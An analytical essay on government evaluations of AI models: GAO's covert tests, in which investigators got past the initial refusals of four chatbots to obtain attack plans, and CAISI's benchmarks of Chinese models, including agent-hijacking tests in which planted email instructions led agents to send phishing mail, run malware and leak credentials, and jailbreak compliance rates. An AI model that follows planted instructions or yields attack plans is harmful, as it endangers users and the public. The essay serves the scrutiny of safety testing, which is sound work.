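In the replies that the press quoted, no company denied the basic result. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system and wrote that "we take the finding seriously", but said it could not verify GAO's findings. It added that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any one of them can be defeated. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond, and SpaceXAI wrote that it works to improve safety with each release. All four said their products had improved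 since the tests. That may well be true, but GAO's spring results can't confirm it.

Anthropic also disputed the comparison between the models, FedScoop reported. GAO did not rank the platforms, but it put them side by side in a table, and readers will compare the columns. Anthropic has a point based on the design alone. Two of the platforms faced a different task from the other two, the investigators improvised their prompts, and the types of account varied, so the results are closer to four case studies than to one experiment.

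GAO and one company disagreed over how to count the results. Walsh, who did not name the company, recalled its representatives saying that of the more than 300 prompts GAO had submitted, about a third had received benign answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections toward something less harmful. Walsh replied that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", and that "we got the nefarious information that we were after".

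The company may have been OpenAI. According to Brinsa, OpenAI wrote in its letter that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policy. That is under 1%, but OpenAI was assessing its own product against its own policy.

Even a 1% rate of harmful responses can be enough for an attacker who keeps asking. If each of 300 prompts had an independent 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one would be 95%. Real prompts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than that. Brinsa adds that each answer can pass on its own while the conversation as a whole provides information for an attack. OpenAI's count and GAO's finding can therefore both be correct, but GAO chose the better unit for judging whether an attacker can succeed.

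However, Walsh dismissed the breakdown too quickly. The share of refusals gives some indication of how much work the safeguards made for the investigators, and a safeguard that turns an hour's work into ten may deter some attackers. Congress would have learned more from the same breakdown for all four platforms than it did from four identical ticks.

### "Circumvented" and "failed"

GAO wrote in its summary that the prompts triggered the safeguards and that it "was able to circumvent" them. Walsh said of the same tests that the safeguards "didn't work" and, according to The Stochastic Parrot, that they "failed".

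Both "circumvented" and "failed" are accurate. "Circumvented" reflects that the safeguards responded and the investigators then worked to get around them. It credits the companies for the refusals, but it could suggest that the attack required special skill. "Failed" describes the outcome, which is what a potential victim cares about. It could make readers think the chatbots handed over plans on request, when all four had refused at first.

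The press was similarly divided. In Nextgov's *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, Dille (2026) wrote that the guardrails "failed to prevent" investigators from developing detailed plans. In Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Gliha and Freeman (2026) wrote that investigators had "bypassed safeguards". The title of ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) leaves open whether the safeguards had any effect.

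Hassan went further than either word, saying that a terrorist can log on and "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. Her statement omits GAO's caution that times vary with the user's experience, and it generalizes from four tests by investigators. A sentence such as "all four platforms refused at first, and GAO got past the refusals in its one test of each" is hardly longer than the headlines and would have avoided most of the confusion.

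### Covert testing as a method

The chief advantage of a covert test is that the company can't prepare for it. A developer that knows a government agency is testing its model could temporarily tighten a filter or watch the agency's account more closely. GAO's investigators got the same product as any customer, with all the filters in place. They also had no access agreement, so they had no need to soften the results to protect one.

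A drawback of covert testing is that the tester sees only the customer's side. Brinsa reports that after the tests ended, one company suspended the undercover account, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. This gap is significant because if a company's staff had spotted the conversation and were ready to call the police, the overall system might have stopped a real attacker even though the chatbot had already given its answer. Anthropic's argument about layers depends on this possibility, which an outside test can neither support nor refute. GAO could have asked each company afterward for its internal records of the account and published what it learned.

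Covert tests are also most useful when they are repeated. The Transportation Security Administration covertly tests passenger and baggage screening at US airports, and in 2015 it set up a process for fixing the weaknesses these tests expose. When GAO reviewed the program, the process had not yet resolved any of them, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts*. The four AI companies say they have already made improvements. GAO could check this by rerunning its original prompts on the current versions, but it would also need new prompts in case the companies have fixed only the conversations GAO discussed with them.

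## The US standards agency's evaluation of DeepSeek, 2025

CAISI released the *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* on 30 September 2025, a year before GAO's assessment. CAISI's evaluation used fixed sets of tasks, so it could report rates and compare models, whereas GAO's investigators held one long, improvised series of exchanges with each chatbot. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described the evaluation as the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading US models. *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek* (Mireles, 2025) gives its length as 69 pages.

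CAISI tested three DeepSeek models: R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. It also compared costs and looked at how widely people use the models.

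### Capability

According to NIST's press release, the best US model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December, includes scores for most of the same models on eight benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
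| CVE-Bench | Exploiting software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Security competition puzzles | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in several languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
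| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5, the best American model, beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on all eight tests, by less than a point on MMLU-Pro and by more than 33 points on Cybench. Opus 4 beat V3.1 on only five. V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, on six. The comparison with gpt-oss matters most to someone who wants a model to download.

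NIST's statement that the best US model solved "over 20% more tasks" in software engineering and cybersecurity is also easy to misread, because the percentage is relative. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks than V3.1, a gap of 12 percentage points. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 84% more.

Cybench has only 40 tasks. With one attempt at each, the 95% confidence intervals would run from roughly 58% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 26% to 55% for V3.1. These don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain that gap, but it could easily explain gpt-oss's lead over V3.1. CAISI also disclosed three instances in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by finding the answer online. Even if all three counted in a single pass through the 40 tasks, they would explain only 7.5 percentage points of GPT-5's lead.

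### Agent hijacking and malicious requests

CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in data that an AI agent will read, such as an email. The score is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

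The other security test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the US reference models that CAISI used for comparison responded to 8%. That ratio is also about 12, so the two results are easy to confuse.

CAISI used R1-0528 for both headline results because it was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, a choice that favored DeepSeek. It is less clear which American models CAISI chose, because NIST's release doesn't list the "frontier" models used in one test or the "reference" models used in the other.

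The ratios depend heavily on which US model is used for comparison. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that in one set of hijacking tests V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading US model in none, so no ratio can be calculated. TechRepublic reported that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models, a ratio of about 9. It also put the US models' response rate to jailbreaks at 5 to 12%. If that range reflects differences between the models, R1-0528 was 8 to 19 times as likely to comply, depending on the US model. The gap varies much less, from 82 to 89 percentage points.

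A ratio is also unstable when its denominator is small. Suppose testers tried to hijack DeepSeek and the US models 100 times each, and succeeded 48 times with DeepSeek and 4 times with the US models. The ratio is 12, but one more success against the US models would lower it to 9.6, and one fewer would raise it to 16. NIST's release doesn't give the number of tasks in either security test, so readers can't tell how much the reported ratio of 12 might change.

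The choice of attack also affects the results. In its earlier work on hijacking, CAISI advised testers to optimize attacks for each system, because a new model may resist familiar attacks and still have weaknesses of its own. American developers may well have trained their models against common jailbreaks. The 8% figure therefore doesn't show what a patient attacker could achieve, as GAO's investigators later demonstrated with ChatGPT and Claude.

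For open-weight models, the jailbreaking and hijacking results also matter to different people. NIST wrote in its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are. A criminal with the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing, so greater resistance to jailbreaking would have been only a small obstacle. Hijacking is a more practical concern, because the victim is an honest user whose agent reads an email containing malicious instructions.

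### The censorship benchmark

CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. It compared the answers with a list of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points and scored each model by the average percentage its answers agreed with.

The evaluation's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the US models did. TechRepublic reported rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for V3.1, and 2 to 3% for the US models. V3.1 was therefore roughly twice as likely as the US models to echo such a narrative in English, and four to six times as likely in Chinese. For a company whose customers all write in English, the English ratio is the more relevant one.

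The House committee's much higher figure of 85% counted stock replies and refusals to prompts chosen to provoke them. CAISI's score measures agreement with propaganda, so a model that refused every question would presumably score close to zero, which makes "censorship" a slightly misleading name for the measure.

Other evidence supports the general finding. In June 2025, China Media Project (2025) cited data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released. CAISI later called R1-0528, which was also DeepSeek's most secure model, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line.

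Language can affect American models as well. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in researchers' tests when they responded in Chinese, and that Chinese state media gets into training data. Some of DeepSeek's higher score in Chinese could therefore come from the text available in that language rather than a decision by the company. The US baseline helps separate these causes, provided that CAISI also tested the American models in Chinese.

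### Why the Kimi scores are not comparable

In November 2025, CAISI reused its censorship benchmark to evaluate Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released that month. Kimi agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. V3.1 had agreed with 12% in Chinese, so a reader might conclude that Kimi was more than twice as bad.

That conclusion would be wrong, because CAISI had added questions and talking points since September. Suppose a model echoes 12 of 100 talking points, and the testers then add 50 more on subjects where it follows the party line especially closely. If it echoes 27 of the new ones, its score rises from 12% to 26% (39 of 150), although the model hasn't changed.

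To its credit, CAISI stated below the chart that the new scores "are not directly comparable" with those in the DeepSeek report. It also scored R1 and R1-0528 on the expanded set, so readers can validly compare them with Kimi, which scores about the same as R1-0528 in Chinese. But the chart omits V3.1, the newest DeepSeek model in the September report, so readers cannot tell from it whether Kimi is more or less censored than that model. CAISI could have solved this by including V3.1 or by also scoring Kimi on the original 190 questions alone.

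This problem affects the capability benchmarks less, since the Kimi table lists all the models' scores on the same named tests. In its summary, CAISI called Kimi "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, which doesn't quite match the table, where Kimi gained nothing on Cybench but almost 14 points on CVE-Bench.

### Cost per solved task

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of one. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use if it uses more tokens or succeeds less often. The cost of a solved task is roughly the price per token times the tokens used per attempt, divided by the share of attempts that succeed.

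Suppose model A charges $1 per million tokens, uses 50,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time. Each attempt costs 5 cents, and each solved task costs 12.5 cents on average. Model B charges twice as much per token but uses only 15,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time, so each attempt costs 3 cents and each solved task costs 6 cents. These differences are larger for agents, because an agent that makes a mistake has to process more text at every later step. SemiAnalysis has made the same argument about American models, calling cost per task the "true north star metric" for pricing.

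CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI chose the smaller model to match V3.1's performance, explained the choice and acknowledged its limits. Matching on performance is reasonable, but the result applies only to this pair of models. NIST's release put the result under the heading "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". V3.1 might have cost less than the full GPT-5 or Opus 4.

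MeriTalk reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more, but the figure meant that GPT-5-mini costs 35% less than V3.1. If a task costs $1 with V3.1 and 65 cents with GPT-5-mini, V3.1 costs about 54% more.

The price comparison also went out of date quickly. An article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC noted that CAISI had used API prices, and that DeepSeek's newer models were more than 50% cheaper with no loss of performance, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Halving V3.1's price, with all else equal, would make DeepSeek 23% cheaper than GPT-5-mini. People who run the weights themselves pay for hardware and electricity instead of API access.

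### What the results mean for app users

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service. TechRepublic wrote that CAISI did this for all the models, but it can't have done so for GPT-5 or Opus 4, because their developers don't release the weights. If CAISI reached those models through their developers' services, any filters there would have improved the American models' results, while DeepSeek's models had only the safeguards from their training. Part of the gap between 94% and 8% might then come from comparing a model alone with a more complete product.

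CAISI's scores are better evidence about a company's own installation of V3.1 than about DeepSeek's app. The app may have filters that make it more censored than the weights, or harder to jailbreak, and it may use a different version of the model. DeepSeek released V3.2 in the same week as the evaluation, as Tom's Hardware (2025) pointed out, and CAISI hadn't tested it. Even for a self-hosted model, the response times and context limits that CAISI reported depend partly on the hardware and settings.

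CAISI's evaluation did not cover how DeepSeek handles users' data. Yet Axios quoted Representative Darin LaHood as hoping that the report would win support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. The hijacking results are relevant to officials who might let an agent act on their behalf, but governments more usually keep an app off official phones because of where it sends users' conversations.

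### The report and the press release

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the release that the report "is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI wrote in the report that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". MeriTalk, which quoted both statements, also noted CAISI's warnings that the results were preliminary and that its measurements had known "methodological limitations".

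CAISI's disclaimer is too modest. GPT-5 was better than V3.1 at the cybersecurity tasks, and there is little point in running such a comparison if nobody may draw that conclusion. But Lutnick's claim is much too broad. "Trailing far behind" fits the results on Cybench and the hijacking tests, but not those on general knowledge, where V3.1 was within about a point of the best US model, or on the six benchmarks where it beat gpt-oss.

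Lutnick also said that the weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI tested models from one Chinese company and none from, for example, France's Mistral, so the results can't support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. Whether relying on a foreign supplier is dangerous also depends on things no benchmark measures, such as whether that supplier might cut off access.

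Even the release's unsigned summary went beyond the findings in one place. It stated that DeepSeek lagged in adoption but was contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models. Both can be true, but TechRepublic reported that in its first four weeks V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on the routing service OpenRouter, about 25% more than the American open-weight baseline. The release also stated that downloads had grown nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but R1 came out that month, so the base was low.

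Most of the numbers in the "Key Findings" match the report, so a reader who stopped there would still have been fairly well informed. But news stories and members of Congress tend to repeat the Secretary's sentence or a single ratio.

### Criticisms and replies

The most detailed attack came from Hartford, a developer who makes AI models with the refusals removed and so has an interest in open weights. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" and stressed that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the weights. That usefully corrects the rumors he was answering, but NIST didn't allege either in its release.

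Hartford's best objection is that CAISI left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and Mistral's, which might have been just as easy to jailbreak. If so, the finding would be about open models in general, not DeepSeek or China. CAISI did include gpt-oss, which Hartford considers very easy to jailbreak, but the headlines combine it with the closed models or leave it out. Reporting gpt-oss separately for each security test would have largely answered this objection. His request for a comparison with older US models such as GPT-3 is less persuasive, because nobody choosing a model in 2025 would have considered GPT-3.

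He also complained that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias. CAISI can reply that it was instructed to look for foreign influence. That explains the omission, but a low score on this benchmark means only that a model rarely repeats the CCP's positions, not that it is neutral.

Hartford is right about the facts of the evaluation's political commissioning. The President's AI Action Plan ordered the work, and CAISI's duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An agency with that job has a reason to want American models to score higher. It could favor them through its choice of benchmarks and comparison models without falsifying any scores.

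The best reply to the charge of bias is that CAISI has also published results that don't suit its political superiors. It disclosed that GPT-5 had looked up answers, and it judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) estimated how far DeepSeek lagged behind the frontier, but also found it cheaper than the US comparison model on five of seven benchmarks. The report explains how CAISI chose that model, and CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which leaves less room for a convenient choice. These later results don't prove that the 2025 choices were neutral, but they make deliberate bias less likely.

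Hartford also objected to the private benchmarks, which outsiders can't reproduce. Secrecy protects the questions from contamination, which is a reasonable case for it when the results agree with public tests. The public tests alone show that V3.1 was behind GPT-5 in capability. For agent hijacking, CAISI has published its improvements to AgentDojo, an open framework for such tests, so others can at least try similar attacks.

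The DeepSeek results are easier to check than the American ones because anyone with enough hardware can still download V3.1 and run Cybench on it. Repeating the tests of GPT-5 and Opus 4 depends on OpenAI and Anthropic keeping those models available unchanged.

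## The US evaluations of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, 2026

In 2026 CAISI assessed two newer Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek had compared models one benchmark at a time. This time it also combined the benchmarks into one score per model, which let it express the gap between Chinese and American models in months. NIST published the V4 results as a web page on 1 May. The main finding was that V4 lags the frontier by about eight months. The GLM-5.2 results followed in July as a 21-page report.

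### From test scores to months

CAISI scored V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains. The table shows the percentages for V4 and three American models, with CAISI's combined scores in the last row.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 (imputed) | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
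| Software engineering | PortBench (private) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 | no score |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
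| All | Combined score in points | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

CAISI estimated overall capability with a method based on item response theory, which comes from the design of exams for people. An average of these percentages would be a poor measure, because 90% on an easy test means less than 90% on a hard one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that the method uses a table of who answered which question correctly to estimate everyone's ability and every question's difficulty together. CAISI treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions.

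Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model succeeds half the time when its ability θ equals the task's difficulty δ, 73% of the time when θ is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference in their abilities, which allows one scale to cover tasks of any difficulty.

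CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. It converted ability into points, as in chess ratings, so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. One unit of θ is therefore about 174 points.

Finally, CAISI plotted each model's points against its release date and fitted a least-squares line through each country's frontier models. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI defined a frontier model as one that outscores every earlier model from the same country, and started the lines at OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support reasoning. The Chinese frontier reaches a given score roughly eight months after the American one. Comparing V4 directly with GPT-5 gives the same lag, since V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about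 eight months old.

CAISI gave no margin of error for its eight-month estimate. It left GPT-5 out of its table and didn't publish the equations of the lines, so readers can only check the estimate by eye on a chart. If GPT-5 scored about 800, like V4, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight months up to GPT-5.5, or 58 points a month. At that rate, V4's 28-point margin of error gives the estimate a rough margin of only half a month in either direction. The choice of benchmarks could easily shift the estimate by more than that.

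### What the points mean

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, a gap of 460 points. Since 10^(460/400) is about 14, GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4's. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% range for this ratio is about 11 to 18. GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving, and a 61% chance when V4 has 10%.

This does not mean that GPT-5.5 solves 14 times as many tasks. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of security puzzles, it solved a little over twice as many as V4. Even the ratio of odds calculated from the two models' solve rates is only about 5. A benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, so a fourteenfold gap in odds on every task can produce a moderate gap in the average. Suppose V4 has a 99% chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and a 5% chance in the other half, for an average of 52%. Multiplying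 its odds by 14 barely changes the easy half and raises the hard half to about 43%, for an average of 71%.

V4's lead over GPT-5.4 mini is much smaller, at 51 points, or about 1.3 times the odds. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(28² + 46²), or about 54 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from −3 to 105. V4 is probably the better model on these tests, but the result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. CAISI sensibly called the two scores similar.

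The errors may well be correlated, because both scores depend on the same estimates of task difficulty. A correlation of only 0.12 would be enough to exclude a difference of zero between the scores. However, GPT-5.4 mini has no score for ARC-AGI-2, where its run had technical problems, so its combined score apparently leaves out one of the five domains.

### What a single score hides

CAISI used the simplest version of item response theory, which treats every task as equally good at distinguishing strong models from weak ones. It said it chose this version for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability in AI evaluation, warns that in more complex versions, two models with the same accuracy can get different ability scores depending on which questions they miss. CAISI's version avoids this when the models take the same tasks with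 the same weights, but it counts a badly written task as much as a good one.

The assumption that each model has only one ability is harder to accept. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, and trailed by 14 to 17 percentage points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. V4's combined score is 199 points lower, which implies that Opus 4.6 has three times the odds of success on every task, even in mathematics. Someone choosing a model for mathematics would do better to use the individual benchmark results instead of the combined score.

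The weights also affect the result. A plain average of the nine benchmarks gives Opus 4.6 a lead of 4.8 percentage points over V4. Averaging within each domain first, which roughly imitates CAISI's weighting, raises the lead to 7.7 points. Weighting by domain is reasonable because three similar mathematics contests would otherwise count for a third of the total. But it also makes ARC-AGI-2 count as much as all three contests together, because it is the only abstract reasoning benchmark in the table.

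CAISI may also have had too few models to rank them reliably. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions and found that the estimation methods able to handle large benchmarks can rank models unreliably when the models are few or their abilities are unevenly spread. CAISI had 35 models, few compared with the number of people who take a typical exam, and didn't name its estimation method. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) was more positive and credited CAISI with reporting combined capability, controlled budgets, held-out tasks and costs together.

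CAISI could settle most of these questions by publishing its table of which model solved which task. Outsiders could then refit the scores with other weights or without a suspect benchmark. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes how such data can also help show whether a benchmark measures the intended skill or something else, such as formatting or contamination. The table could identify private tasks only by number, without revealing their content.

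### Why DeepSeek's results looked better

According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own data showed V4 performing about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek compares V4 with both in its model card, Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. But DeepSeek (2026) drew a more modest conclusion in its technical report, writing that V4's reasoning fell marginally short of GPT-5.4 and trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". In the company's internal tests of agents, V4 only approached Opus 4.5, an older model.

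CAISI didn't mention DeepSeek's estimate, which makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The two organizations' estimates differed by two to five months, not six. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes the company's estimate as broadly consistent with an American lead of roughly seven months.

Little evidence suggests that DeepSeek misreported its scores. Codesota's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Max* (2026), a compilation of published results, lists 90.1% on GPQA-Diamond, where CAISI measured 90%. It lists 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, where CAISI measured 74%, but CAISI's scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. The larger gap appears on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, for which DeepSeek had reported no scores.

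Two of those three are not public, which suggests that DeepSeek's model may have seen the public tests in training, but the software scores are weaker evidence of this than they appear. V4 fell from 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified to 44% on the private PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini fell by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%, and Opus 4.6 fell from 79% to 60%. PortBench may just be harder and better at separating models. Contamination could still have raised the public scores, perhaps for American models as well.

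DeepSeek may also have chosen benchmarks that suited its model. CAISI found that V4 was weaker on tests DeepSeek had not selected, which is useful for a buyer to know whatever the cause.

### Did CAISI choose its benchmarks in advance?

CAISI wrote that it "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" and so did not pick benchmarks after seeing the results. This commitment matters because V4's lag comes mostly from three of the nine tests. But CAISI gave no date for the commitment and cited no earlier list, so outsiders can't verify the claim.

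The best public evidence of when CAISI chose the V4 tests is the set it used before. NIST's table for Kimi K2 Thinking, from late 2025, had eight benchmarks, four of which appear again in the V4 table. The other five benchmarks in the V4 table are new, and they include the three on which V4 did worst. CAISI had good reason to replace old tests, since the best models were already scoring near 90% on some of them, and it could have chosen the new ones months before it saw V4. The record is consistent with CAISI's statement, but it would also be consistent with CAISI choosing the tests later.

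The commitment covers the suite but not how CAISI presented it. One chart on the page shows benchmarks that DeepSeek reported beside benchmarks from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". A reader who sees only that chart will miss the mathematics results, where V4 did well.

GLM-5.2 is a better test, because CAISI had published its list of benchmarks for V4 six weeks before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI kept eight of the nine benchmarks. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, its only abstract reasoning benchmark, and added ExploitBench, a public Carnegie Mellon University test in which models turn software flaws into working attacks. CAISI didn't explain the change. V4 had scored one of its worst results on ARC-AGI-2, so dropping it hardly suggests a bias against Chinese models.

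The new mix of tests makes the two assessments harder to compare, and it could account for some of the apparent drop in China's lag from eight months to six. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, but GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight shared tests. The exception was CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4's score was only an estimate.

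Costa found a similar problem in the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete. Seven models had scores under both the old and new versions, and the new version stretched the differences between them by about 21% on a logarithmic scale. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch would take roughly 23 to 31 models scored on both versions. CAISI's method can link old and new tests through models that took both, but CAISI hasn't disclosed how many did.

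CAISI could, with little effort, commit to its methods in a way that others can check, by publishing a dated list of benchmarks, weights and settings before a model comes out. For a private benchmark, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the questions. The hash reveals nothing about the questions but lets others verify later that they haven't changed. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for AI evaluations, recommends pre-registration partly so that readers can see whether the analysis led the evaluators to revise their goals.

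### PortBench and the imputed score

In PortBench, a model gets a working command-line tool and has to rewrite it in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes. This is realistic work that a computer can grade.

CAISI built the tasks and keeps them private, which guards against contamination but prevents outsiders from checking for broken tasks or unfair tests. CAISI didn't disclose the number of tasks, though doing so would have been harmless. It promised detailed write-ups of PortBench and its scoring method, but neither appears on NIST's list of updates, which runs to December 2026.

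CAISI also included PortBench in its capability comparison without explaining how partial scores entered the statistical model. The formula for p assumes that an AI model either solves a task or fails it, but a PortBench solution can pass, say, 60% of its test cases. CAISI left PortBench out of its cost comparison because its method there couldn't handle continuous scores.

CAISI ran V4 and GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, at least for the GLM-5.2 report. Its private test questions therefore left its systems only when it tested American models. Contracts may well forbid training on those questions, but if they leaked into training data anyway, the American models would score higher.

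V4's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond has a different weakness, because CAISI imputed the score from V4's results on a subset of the 285 tasks. Suppose V4 had tried 100 tasks and solved 40. If the remaining 185 were harder, and the model of ability and difficulty predicted a 28% success rate on them, the imputed score would be (40 + 52) / 285, or 32%.

That is a reasonable way to fill a gap, and better than reporting 40%. But CAISI did not disclose how many tasks V4 attempted or why testing stopped there. Its GLM-5.2 report gives margins of error for the fully measured scores but not for this one. If the prediction also drew on V4's results in other domains, the cyber score would partly reflect V4's mathematical ability. Cyber counts for a fifth of the overall weight, and this is the only cyber result for V4 in the table.

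### Settings that changed the results

The GLM-5.2 report is more open about choices that affect scores than most official assessments are. CAISI ran a compressed FP8 version of the model, which stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. This makes the results more relevant to Z.ai's customers, though someone who downloads the 16-bit version might get slightly better performance.

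CAISI reproduced Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test, to check that neither compression nor a configuration error had damaged the model. For V4 it reproduced only the GPQA-Diamond score. Reproducing a developer's scores is very good practice, since a badly configured model could otherwise look weak. But the check would miss small losses, because GLM-5.2's GPQA-Diamond score has a standard error of 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 4 points either way. Results on short questions are also weak evidence about long agent tasks, in which small errors can accumulate.

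The wording of the instructions made a larger difference. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower. On SMT 2025, a drop of that size would lower GLM-5.2's score from 97.8% to roughly 88 to 93% and move it from second place to last among the five models in CAISI's table. CAISI didn't make clear whether the other models received the same prompt. Using a developer's recommended prompt is fair if the evaluator does the same for every developer.

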